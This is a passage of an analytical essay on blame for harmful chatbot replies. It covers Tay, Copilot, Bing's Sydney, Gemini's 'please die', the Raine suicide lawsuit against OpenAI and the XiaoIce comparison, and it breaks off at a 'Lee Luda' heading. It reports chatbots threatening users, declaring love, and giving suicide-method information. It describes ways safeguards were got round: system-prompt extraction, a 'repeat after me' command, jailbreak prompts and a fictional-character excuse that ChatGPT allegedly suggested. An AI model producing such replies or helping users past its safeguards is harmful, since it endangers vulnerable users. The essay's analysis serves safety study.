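In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson adds that Microsoft should have known better because "the established state of the art was of a higher standard." Her claim has some support. Developers usually taught chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler" or "genocide," according to a report carried by WGBH (2016), a public broadcaster in Boston. Microsoft had given Tay safe, prewritten answers about the death of Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police in 2014, and sources at the company told BuzzFeed News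 that the bot also had filters for vulgarity. The company evidently expected people to raise inflammatory subjects and had a way to handle them, but did not apply it to Hitler.

Bryson was answering Alex Champandard, another AI developer, who had written that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. She replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, while Tay was a single finished bot that Microsoft had made and encouraged many people to talk to. Champandard's comparison works best for the repeat command, since the user wrote every word that came out, but Tay still posted those words from Microsoft's own account, whereas Photoshop does not publish its users' pictures on Adobe's behalf.

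### The reply that nobody can foresee every attack

The best defense of companies in Microsoft's position is in Lee's blog post, where he wrote that they cannot fully predict every way people might misuse a system "without learning from mistakes." Users can keep finding new ways to misuse a system after its testers have had to stop.

Scherer gives further reasons for leniency toward developers. Rules of politeness vary between cultures and situations, so no developer can program all of them. Preventing a system from learning bad things may also keep it from learning good ones. A notice asking people not to send racist tweets would not have deterred the people who sent them. Yet he doubts blaming the users would work, because a system may pick up bad behavior from thousands of small contributions, some of them from people who meant no harm or did not know it was learning from them. For this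 reason, he expects the law to give developers some duty to guard against corruption.

Blaming users is a sound defense when the attack is new. If a company had tested its bot against hostile users, blocked obvious slurs and released it to a small audience first, a trick that no expert had considered would explain most of what was surprising about the result. The attack on Tay was not new, because users asked a bot that repeated what people said to repeat offensive things. A company can also limit the effects of an attack it did not foresee by having someone approve tweets before publication, at least when a reviewer can recognize the result as offensive.

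Lee was defending a first mistake, so his argument gets weaker each time it is used, because companies that released public chatbots after March 2016 knew what had happened to Tay.

### Copilot and the "intentionally crafted" prompts

Microsoft gave a similar explanation in February 2024, when people posted disturbing replies from Copilot, the assistant it was adding to Windows and Office. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes two exchanges. In one, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot not to use emojis because they would cause "extreme pain." Copilot used one, apologized, used emojis three more times and wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. In the other, Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all." Copilot first told him that he had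 a lot to live for, but then suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for and was not a worthy person, and ended with a devil emoji.

After investigating, Microsoft said that the behavior was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems" and that people using the service as intended would not see it. Fraser denied this, telling Bloomberg he had done nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky." Microsoft separately told Gizmodo that his conversation probably included attempts to trigger inappropriate replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Tells User 'Maybe You Don't Have Anything to Live For'*.

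Fraser may have been testing Copilot, but a chatbot has no access to a user's intentions except through the text it receives. If a man who is testing Copilot and a man who is thinking of suicide send it the same messages, with everything else the same, they face the same chance of a cruel reply. Fraser's opening was ordinary, so his motives cannot settle whether Copilot was safe. It would help to know whether earlier messages had steered the conversation and how many times he had tried before he got the reply he posted.

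The emoji request is closer to Microsoft's description, because few people would sincerely say that an emoji causes them extreme pain. However, the user was asking Copilot to leave out emojis it would usually include, and no safety system existed to prevent that. The user may have meant to provoke a bad response, but the request didn't obviously bypass a safeguard.

Microsoft could check its claim about intended use by counting in its logs how often Copilot gave such replies to people who raised suicide in ordinary language, but its statement contained no such figure. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, keeps an online monitor of AI incidents. Two of the monitor's AI-written summaries give different accounts of the case, and neither is independent evidence of what happened. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) attributes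 the replies to prompt injection (here, a user's attempt to override the system's safeguards). OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) adds that users also reported harmful replies in standard use.

### How often users ask for it

Collections of real conversations give a better idea of how often users seek the harmful replies they get. Schneider and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations that some 210,000 people had with 25 models on a free website between April and August 2023. They kept the English conversations, removed prompts that looked automated, and drew a random sample of 500 conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool gave at least one message a high toxicity score. They then read back from the most toxic message in each conversation to see what had led to it.

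In most cases the user demanded or provoked the toxic content. Sometimes the user only hinted at it, and very rarely the model produced it unprompted. One user asked for a dialogue that included a word for a body part but said explicitly that it should not be erotic, and the model wrote an erotic one. The researchers also disagreed with the moderation tool in 8% of the conversations. For example, the tool flagged a programmer who wanted to "remove these children," meaning elements of a web page.

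This is the most direct evidence that users are the usual source of toxic exchanges. The researchers go too far, however, when they conclude that strict regulation seems unnecessary, "assuming that users do not intentionally abuse them," because many users in their sample did. Most of the models were also small, dated from 2023 and had fewer restrictions than ChatGPT, so they may have attracted people looking for content they could not get elsewhere.

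Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao and colleagues collected conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their logs. At least one of two automated tools flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of replies as toxic. The researchers also found that people had used seven popular jailbreak prompts nearly 10,000 times in total, with success rates from 16% to 71%. That implies about 5,100 toxic replies, or 3% of all the toxic replies in the collection. The true share due to jailbreaks must be higher, because people also used other prompts and kept talking after a jailbreak had worked. But the figures suggest that many toxic replies did not require a well-known jailbreak.

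In April and May 2023, the tools flagged as toxic a larger share of ChatGPT's replies in the same logs than of users' messages. After June, the share of toxic replies fell sharply, to below that of users' messages. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an update that OpenAI released on June 27. If they are right, the update prevented many toxic replies while users were still sending toxic messages.

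*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly up to October 2025. The table gives the percentage of messages that each of two tools flagged as toxic.

| Chatbot | Users' messages (OpenAI's tool) | Replies (OpenAI's tool) | Users' messages (Detoxify) | Replies (Detoxify) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
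| Perplexity | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Grok | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

On all five services, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This pattern would be expected if users manipulate chatbots into toxic replies, but a correlation over whole conversations does not show whether the user or the chatbot became toxic first. A flirtatious or violent story will also raise the toxicity scores of both.

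The product also seems to matter. Both tools flagged Grok's replies more than twice as often as ChatGPT's, but they flagged Grok users' messages only 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as ChatGPT users' messages. Differences in how users write seem too small to explain the whole gap, although Grok's users may ask for offensive things in polite language. The results for Claude are unreliable because they come from only 946 conversations. All the figures come from conversations that people chose to share, so they probably leave out many embarrassing or distressing exchanges.

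None of these studies measures harmful output directly. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual, and much of that material may have been fiction that harmed nobody. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) also gives examples that the tool failed to flag, including a story in which a teacher asks a class of boys for a volunteer to be hanged. A friendly reply that congratulates a man on stopping his medication contains no toxic language, so a toxicity score would probably not detect it, and the exchange would be missing from these statistics.

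## Harm without an attack, and the claim of misuse

Some of the most serious harmful replies went to people who were not trying to provoke them. Companies have still attributed several of these replies to what the user did, such as talking for too long or breaking the terms of use. These explanations are harder to assess than Microsoft's account of Tay, because not all the users were pranksters and much of the evidence is private.

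### Bing's threats and declarations of love

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot, built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within ten days the chatbot, which sometimes used its internal code name, Sydney, had threatened several users. It also told *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife, and he could not sleep afterward.

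The users probed the chatbot to very different degrees. Roose did so deliberately, asking during a two-hour conversation about its "shadow self," the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of the part of a personality that people hide. He later admitted that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. His questions help explain why it wrote about wanting to be human and to destroy things. They explain its declarations of love less well, since he had not asked for any and it kept making them after he changed the subject.

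Before the chatbot threatened Marvin von Hagen, he had attacked it by getting it to reveal its confidential instructions, which he posted on Twitter. Five days later he asked it an ordinary question, what it thought of him. The chatbot searched the web, found his tweet and wrote that "my rules are more important than not harming you." The attack seems to have affected this reply only through the tweet the chatbot found. Another user asked about the release of the second *Avatar* film, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022.

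Microsoft attributed the behavior to very long sessions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes copying the user's tone. It added that this took "a lot of prompting," so most people would not see it. Roose's conversation was long enough to fit the first explanation, but it fits the second poorly because he was not expressing romantic interest in the chatbot.

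About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited sessions to five turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and made the chatbot end the conversation if anyone asked about its feelings. The strange replies became much harder to get. This is weak evidence that long conversations had caused them, because Microsoft also rewrote the system prompt, telling the chatbot to stop when it disagreed with a user and to refuse to discuss sentience. The company later raised the limit to 30 turns.

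The limit does show that Microsoft controlled how long people could talk to its chatbot. A user did not misuse the chatbot by sending a sixteenth question that it accepted. Microsoft had also been testing the chatbot in India, and in November 2022 a user posted an exchange on Microsoft's support forum in which the chatbot answered a threat to report it with "You are irrelevant and doomed." If the exchange is genuine, the company could have known about such replies more than two months before the launch.

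### Gemini's "please die"

In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan asked Google's Gemini about the problems of older adults. The published transcript is mostly coursework questions on subjects such as retirement income and elder abuse. His last message was a pasted quiz question about children who live with their grandparents. Gemini replied that he was "a waste of time and resources" and ended with "Please die. Please."

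This case shows fewer signs of manipulation than any other famous incident. The student had not asked for role-play or written anything hostile. The earlier questions about abuse may have made cruel language slightly more likely, but many students ask such questions without getting a reply like this. Some readers suspected a hidden instruction, and although a transcript can't completely rule one out, nobody has shown that it existed.

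Google did not blame the student, whose behavior explains almost nothing about Gemini's reply. It told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses," that this reply broke its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. But the reply was grammatical, addressed to the reader and consistently cruel, so it was not nonsense. Chance in sampling may explain why Gemini produced it on that occasion, but not why the model could produce it at all. Google's statement does little more than describe the failure, and it does not explain why the output filter let the reply through.

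### What the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They quote replies in which ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see how ill he was, and offered to help him write a suicide note.

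The Raines call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." They say OpenAI gave GPT-4o a memory for personal details, human-like warmth and a tendency to agree with users, all to keep people talking. Their seven claims include negligence and strict liability for a defective design. Under strict liability, a maker can be liable even if it was careful. They say that under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an "intended or reasonably foreseeable" use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A company therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that it did not intend the product to be used that way.

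Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI's software detected. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ended a conversation. They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to supply the full text of a copyrighted book. They also count 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages and 213 in Adam's. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because a chatbot's replies are usually longer than a user's messages, and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

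Their evidence on sycophancy also includes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI was describing an update that it released about two weeks after Adam died and withdrew in late April 2025. The update cannot have affected his conversations, although earlier versions of the model may also have been sycophantic.

### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI argued that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause of the death, the harm resulted at least partly from how Adam had used ChatGPT. OpenAI described that use as improper, unauthorized, unintended and "unforeseeable," according to Futurism. TechSpot reports that the company's terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide or self-harm and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts. The terms also require anyone under 18 to have a parent's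 permission.

The company's lawyers also said that ChatGPT had pointed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. This part of the answer most resembles a claim of manipulation. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act," Carrier Management (2025) reports.

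Both sides' accounts of the warnings could be true. The Raines say that ChatGPT sometimes listed crisis resources before continuing with the subject. A hundred referrals would be much less impressive if they accompanied harmful answers than if they replaced them. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively, and that the company has given the court full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check how often a referral ended the discussion.

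OpenAI also argued that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT," because Adam had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, Asianet Newsable reports. The complaint likewise quotes him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His history may make it harder to prove that the replies caused his death. It can also explain why he asked about suicide, but not why ChatGPT gave him information about methods when it was supposed to refuse.

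### Where the cases stand

The *Raine* case has not reached a verdict. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge took over the group (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The Raines had opposed this and OpenAI had supported it. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

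A central question is still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules of product liability. The answer affects how far OpenAI can defend itself by claiming misuse. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines can argue that its design was unsafe in any foreseeable use, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. If it is a service, they would probably have to show that OpenAI was careless.

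Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies had raised the question earlier. Harwell and Tiku recount in *Grok's Nazi tirade sparks debate* that her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after a companion on the company's Character.AI app encouraged him to "come home." Those two words would be harmless in most conversations, so there would have been no reason for a filter that examined them alone to block them.

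Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service and its output protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it, and she said she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage. Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, describes the ruling more broadly, as a finding that the language model is a product and its output is not protected speech. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The California court does not have to follow Conway's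 ruling.

State attorneys general have since brought claims against which misuse is less of a defense. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety. If a company misled parents about how well its safeguards worked, it can't defend itself by saying that a teenager got around them. The states' complaints cite the ease of getting around some safeguards as evidence.

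### Breaking the terms and manipulating the chatbot

OpenAI's list of improper uses combines acts that have little in common. A 15-year-old who asks for help with algebra without a parent's permission breaks the terms, and a man who openly writes that he wants to die may be breaking them too. Neither is tricking the chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

The terms of use are a contract, so they may affect who is liable. They don't determine what caused a reply, because the company can rewrite them without changing what happened in a conversation. If OpenAI had not prohibited questions about self-harm, Adam's messages would have had the same effect on the model. The prohibition, which the company wrote, does affect how people see the event, because they tend to pick out whatever broke a rule as the cause.

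Disguising one's intentions is closer to manipulation, since it is a way to get past a refusal. According to the Raines, Adam did this at least once. When ChatGPT resisted a question about a method, he said he was "building a character," and it then answered. But they also allege that ChatGPT had suggested the excuse. An earlier reply had offered help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle," and added that ChatGPT was there for him if he had personal reasons. If the quotation is fair, Adam did not have to find the workaround himself.

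The Raines blame the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. They say ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. A model trained to follow both rules would refuse an open request but answer it if the user gave a thin excuse. Novelists do ask about self-harm for their work, so OpenAI had a reason to give users the benefit of the doubt. That reason is much weaker once a user has spent months describing his own suicidal thoughts in the same account.

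Adam also differs from the people who made Tay repeat slurs. They wanted the result and were in little danger from it. A safeguard against self-harm exists to protect users, including from their own wishes at the worst moment. A psychiatric ward that locks up its medicines expects some patients to look for the key. If a patient finds it taped to the cupboard door, the hospital can truthfully say that he broke the rules, but the lock was there to protect patients who would try to get the medicines.

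Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Harwell and Tiku that tricking a chatbot into saying terrible things is less interesting if it doesn't show how the model normally performs. He was discussing Grok, but his standard also applies to *Raine*. A one-line excuse is evidence of how the model normally performs because many other distressed teenagers could think of it.

Someone with access to the sealed transcripts could settle much of this by counting how many of the harmful replies followed a disguised request and how many followed an open one. Engineers could also replay the conversations without the excuses to see whether ChatGPT still answered. The Raines quote several replies that did not depend on a disguise, including one on the last night in which ChatGPT wrote, "I know what you're asking."

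### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI itself has described a fault that could explain such replies. *Helping people when they need it most*, which it published on the day the Raines sued, acknowledges that safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

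One possible cause is that the model predicts each reply from everything before it. By the two-hundredth message, its standing instructions are a small part of that text, and most of the rest is the conversation, including the model's own earlier replies. If those were intimate and accepting, another such reply is a more likely continuation than a sudden refusal. Post-training may also have included few conversations this long. OpenAI has not published an analysis that separates these possible causes.

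Long conversations would be riskier even if safeguards never weakened, because they give the chatbot more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.5% over five replies and 26% over 300. If the safeguards weaken and p rises to 1%, the chance over 300 replies is about 95%. The Raines allege that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, roughly half of which would have been replies. A safeguard that seems reliable when testers try it once may therefore fail a heavy user within days.

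According to the Raines' complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's single-message test for handling requests for self-harm instructions. Its score fell to 73.5% in a later test with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next model, GPT-5. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole gap. The lower score is still the better guide to how the chatbot treated someone who talked to it for hours, and OpenAI could measure it without waiting for a lawsuit.

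Checking messages one at a time has a related weakness. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that a message may look harmless by itself while the pattern across one or more conversations is worrying. The Raines say that the last photograph Adam sent received a self-harm score of 0%, although he had been discussing suicide for months. If so, a technical fault also contributed, because the software that scored the photograph evidently did not take that history into account.

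OpenAI has since announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, in *Update on mental health related work*. On May 14, 2026, it described an update that helps ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, the company's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant found a 39% improvement in safe responses in cases of suicide and self-harm and a 52% improvement in cases of harm to others.

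Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If "39%" means a relative increase and 60% of responses were safe before, about 83% would be safe afterwards. If only 40% were safe before, about 56% would be. The improvement still suggests that the earlier failures came partly from design, because OpenAI reduced them without any change in how distressed people write.

### What a maker can watch and foresee

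Users' choices do affect what a chatbot writes, and this part of the misuse defense is correct. In most conversations the user does not ask about suicide, and ChatGPT does not raise it. Someone who lies about why he wants information also makes it harder for a chatbot to give the right answer, just as he would for a pharmacist.

A company also cannot watch everything. Other plaintiffs told the Superior Court of California that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The Raines cite a claim that OpenAI's moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Even if it were that accurate on every message, and each user sent only one a week, it would misjudge 1.4 million messages a week. Some of these would come from novelists, nurses and people grieving for a friend, and abruptly ending the conversation could hurt them. Human reviewers would also have to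 read many private conversations.

But the Raines mainly allege that OpenAI's software flagged Adam's messages hundreds of times and that no action followed. A company can act on the clearest warnings without having employees read chats. For example, its chatbot could stop discussing suicide methods for the rest of a conversation after a message scores above 90%, although this would also block some legitimate questions from novelists. Carrier Management reports that after the suit OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager may be in distress. This suggests that such measures were feasible, though it does not prove that OpenAI was negligent earlier.

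The weakest part of the defense is the claim that the use was "unforeseeable." OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users and wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" how its safeguards could fail them. OpenAI may not have known that this boy would use a fictional character as an excuse, but it knew that suicidal people were using ChatGPT and that some would keep talking to it.

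Foreseeability is a better argument in other cases. In the Florida State University suit, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, Law360 reports. The strength of that argument depends on what he wrote to the chatbot. If he asked scattered questions that thousands of harmless people also ask, neither a person nor a program could have identified him as a threat. If he described his plan, OpenAI would be in much the same position as in *Raine*, where the user, by his parents' account, had told the chatbot what he meant to do.

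## Socio-technical explanations

Socio-technical explanations attribute a harmful reply to the combination of a chatbot, its users and the setting in which a company deploys it. Whether the company could have foreseen the reply depends on the same combination. The term "socio-technical" covers four independent claims: that harm arises from the interaction between people and a system, that it comes from weak control across an organization, that it reproduces social inequality, and that nobody can judge safety by testing a model alone.

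### Harm that arises between people and a system

In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) studied how people reacted to Microsoft's Tay. They looked for recurring themes in 1,000 tweets about the bot, each by a different user, from the two weeks after its release. Some people saw Tay as a victim and blamed human morals. One wrote that it takes a village to raise a child, and that a child raised by Twitter turns out a racist troll. Others saw Tay as a threat and blamed technology that had escaped human control, bringing up Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy find neither explanation satisfying.

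Neff and Nagy's alternative is "symbiotic agency," which builds on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which a person gets something done through somebody else. Twitter users acted through Tay, and Tay relied on their messages to converse. What the bot could do also depended on what people thought it was for. Microsoft meant it as entertainment for young people, but many users saw it as an objective picture of humanity.

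Users' expectations affect whether a chatbot's abusive output counts as a failure. Parry, an older chatbot that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built to imitate a paranoid person, was often crude and abusive. Its users expected that, so its outbursts counted as a success. The same words from a bot that a company had advertised as a friendly teenager would have caused a scandal.

The study is limited, however, as an explanation of Tay's tweets. Neff and Nagy examined what people wrote about Tay, and they state that explaining how and why it became antisocial was not their goal. The concept of "symbiotic agency" correctly rules out single-actor explanations, but it doesn't identify which action by which person made the difference.

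### Weak control across an organization

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are bound to happen in some complicated systems, because small faults combine in ways nobody expects and spread before anyone can step in. The engineer Nancy Leveson also looks at the whole system, but she treats accidents as failures of control that better design can prevent.

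Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, summarize an argument against older safety methods. Safety engineers used to examine how each part of a system could fail and add up the results. That works for a fixed industrial process, but not where people and software interact freely, because harm can then occur even when every part does what its designers intended.

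*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes the diagrams used in STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's model of accidents. In these diagrams, controllers give commands, actuators carry them out, and sensors report what happened. A controller relies on a "process model," a picture of the thing it controls, and that picture may be wrong. For a chatbot, commands run from managers to engineers to the software, and information about the conversations should run back up the same chain.

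| Part of the diagram | In a chatbot | How control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Managers who approve a launch, engineers who write the system prompt | A manager approves an update without asking how it behaves with hostile users |
| Actuators | Training updates, system prompt, output filter, off switch | The filter blocks slurs but not coded insults |
| Controlled process | Conversations between the model and its users | Users find a command that nobody tested |
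| Sensors | Logs, automatic warnings, complaints | Complaints arrive at night and nobody reads them |
| Process model | What the staff believe about the chatbot and its users | The staff assume that most conversations are short and friendly |

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such failures in advance. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to avoid, draw the control diagram, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen. For example, the loss might be a user's death, and the hazard a chatbot that gives a suicidal person information about methods. One unsafe control action is to flag a message but let the conversation continue, as the Raines allege OpenAI's software did. The analysts would then look for possible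 causes, such as the company never having decided who or what should act on a flag.

A control explanation extends a technical one. xAI attributed the July 2025 incident to an update that had restored old instructions. A control explanation includes both that cause and the review that let the update through.

### Why some critics reject the word "glitch"

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, in *Race After Technology* (2019), and the data journalist Meredith Broussard, in *More than a Glitch* (2023), object to calling discriminatory output a glitch. The word suggests a brief, accidental fault in a sound system. They argue that if computer systems keep harming the groups that a society already treats badly, the harm is not an accident, and repairing one instance will not prevent the next.

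Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Some people contribute more to the web than others, and harassment drives some away. A model trained on web text therefore learns more from people who already dominate public conversation, and it picks up their prejudices.

Tay's behavior partly fits a socio-technical explanation. It insulted the game designer Zoe Quinn and joined in the harassment of the critic Anita Sarkeesian. Online mobs had already targeted both women, and New America observes that Tay continued an existing pattern on Twitter, though Microsoft had not intended it to. The designer Caroline Sinders, quoted by Neff and Nagy, wrote of Tay's racism and harassment that "these are not bugs; they are features," because Microsoft had built them into software that talks to the public.

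Weidinger and colleagues note that safeguards can also be unequal, because filters may remove a disproportionate amount of material from some groups. For example, a filter that treats "gay man" as a warning sign would block some hateful replies, but also harmless ones to gay users. The overall toxicity score could improve while the chatbot served those users worse.

The argument about inequality concerns patterns, so it explains some incidents much better than others. When Tay came back online by accident and told its followers several times a second to take a rest, that was a glitch. Gemini's message telling a student to "please die" is also hard to connect to the student's social position. But when a chatbot repeatedly insults the same minorities, treating each insult as an isolated error misses what the insults have in common.

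### Testing the model, the conversation and society

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing safety at three layers, using misinformation as an example. Capability tests evaluate the model and its parts in isolation, such as by measuring how often it states something false. Human interaction tests measure whether people believe the falsehood, which depends on who they are and whether the app labels it. Systemic impact tests measure effects on institutions, such as changes in trust in the news. These effects may be visible across a society even when they are too small to notice in one conversation.

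The same layers apply to conversations about suicide. A capability test checks whether a chatbot refuses a direct request for a method. An interaction test would follow lonely people who use it every night for a month. A study of systemic impact might examine whether fewer people call crisis lines after chatbots become popular. A chatbot could pass the capability test and do badly on the other two.

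Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety tests that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 10, 2023, and found few tests of human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage within the capability layer was also narrow. Of the 83 tests for stereotyped, toxic or otherwise unfair portrayals of groups, 17% dealt with gender and occupation, while the collection did not cover subjects such as religion, nationality and age. Companies have since added some tests of long conversations, as OpenAI did for self-harm.

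This claim is useful for explanation because a company will probably overlook causes it never measures, though it does not by itself explain any harmful reply. If a company tests only the model, its engineers will have evidence about the model's faults but very little about the effects of a public feed or a lonely user.

### XiaoIce and Tay

Comparisons between chatbots can test these claims. The most famous is between Tay and XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in May 2014. Neff and Nagy report that Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, which had 20 million registered users by 2016. They write that "the same code" worked well on Chinese social networks and became a "racist sociopath" among American users. If the code really was the same, the cause of the difference must lie in the setting.

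One difference was the platform. Neff and Nagy describe Chinese networks as less public, and a private chat gives a troll no audience. But according to Fortune (2016), XiaoIce also had 40 million followers on Weibo, an open network much like Twitter. Privacy can explain only part of XiaoIce's better record.

Censorship was another factor. Fortune points out that XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored web, and that the authorities would probably have shut down any trolls. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, adds that people who fear losing their accounts restrain themselves, which may protect the bot.

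Censorship still did not make XiaoIce fully predictable. In 2017 it and another bot, BabyQ, disappeared from the messaging service QQ after giving unwelcome political answers, as Li and Jourdan (2017) report in *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas*. XiaoIce had said its dream was to go to the United States, and BabyQ had said it was no great fan of the Communist Party. Neither answer was hateful or dangerous, but each was a serious failure in China, because what counts as a malfunction depends on the society as well as the software.

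XiaoIce and Tay also differed more in code and data than the phrase "the same code" suggests. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that until 2017 XiaoIce's main chat system chose its replies from stored text instead of composing them. Its developers removed inappropriate material from the store and kept only replies that suited XiaoIce's character. They designed that character after studying users who did not swear or bully, and they wrote replies by hand for occasions when the bot might otherwise say something offensive. Tay learned partly from comedians' material, and it apparently had the "repeat after me" command.

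This evidence is limited because Zhou and colleagues published more than two years after Tay's failure, and Microsoft may have added some of the safeguards in response to it. But a test from the time also suggests that XiaoIce was harder to corrupt. McEleny (2016), in *Microsoft's WeChat-based AI bot Xiaobing isn't racist like Tay*, reports that the news site Tech in Asia tried to do to XiaoIce on WeChat what trolls had done to Tay, and that the bot seemed less impressionable. (Xiaobing is another spelling of its Chinese name.) If the journalists' messages reached the bot, censors cannot have been its only protection. However, this test was much weaker than the attack on Tay, because it involved a few journalists rather than thousands of trolls.

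Censorship and code are hard to separate when a company builds a country's restrictions into its product. OnMSFT's *Microsoft's Chinese chatbot avoids politics, including chat about Donald Trump* cites a CNN report that Microsoft may have adjusted XiaoIce to avoid sensitive topics.

The chatbot Mitsuku allows a cleaner comparison with Tay, because its attackers came from the same forum and no government was censoring them. Lauren Kunze, head of its maker, Pandorabots, said that trolls had organized on 4chan to corrupt it several times and failed (quoted from Quartz in Mind Matters, 2018). Mitsuku could remember what a user told it within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it would repeat to everyone. This account comes from the maker, and approving new knowledge would not have blocked Tay's repeat command, which required no learning. Even so, it suggests that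 a company's controls can protect a bot without a censored internet.

Microsoft's next American chatbot, Zo, supports the same conclusion. Microsoft released it in the same country as Tay but changed the bot, which a tester quoted in the AI Incident Database called "a censored Tay." Quartz then criticized Zo for being too politically correct.

On this evidence, differences in control probably explain more of the gap between XiaoIce and Tay than Chinese censorship does. Rinna, a Japanese version of XiaoIce that Microsoft launched in 2015, could help test this because Japan does not police online speech as China does. If Rinna had the same controls as XiaoIce and faced similar provocation, its rate of hateful replies would help show how much of XiaoIce's good record came from censorship.

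### Lee Luda

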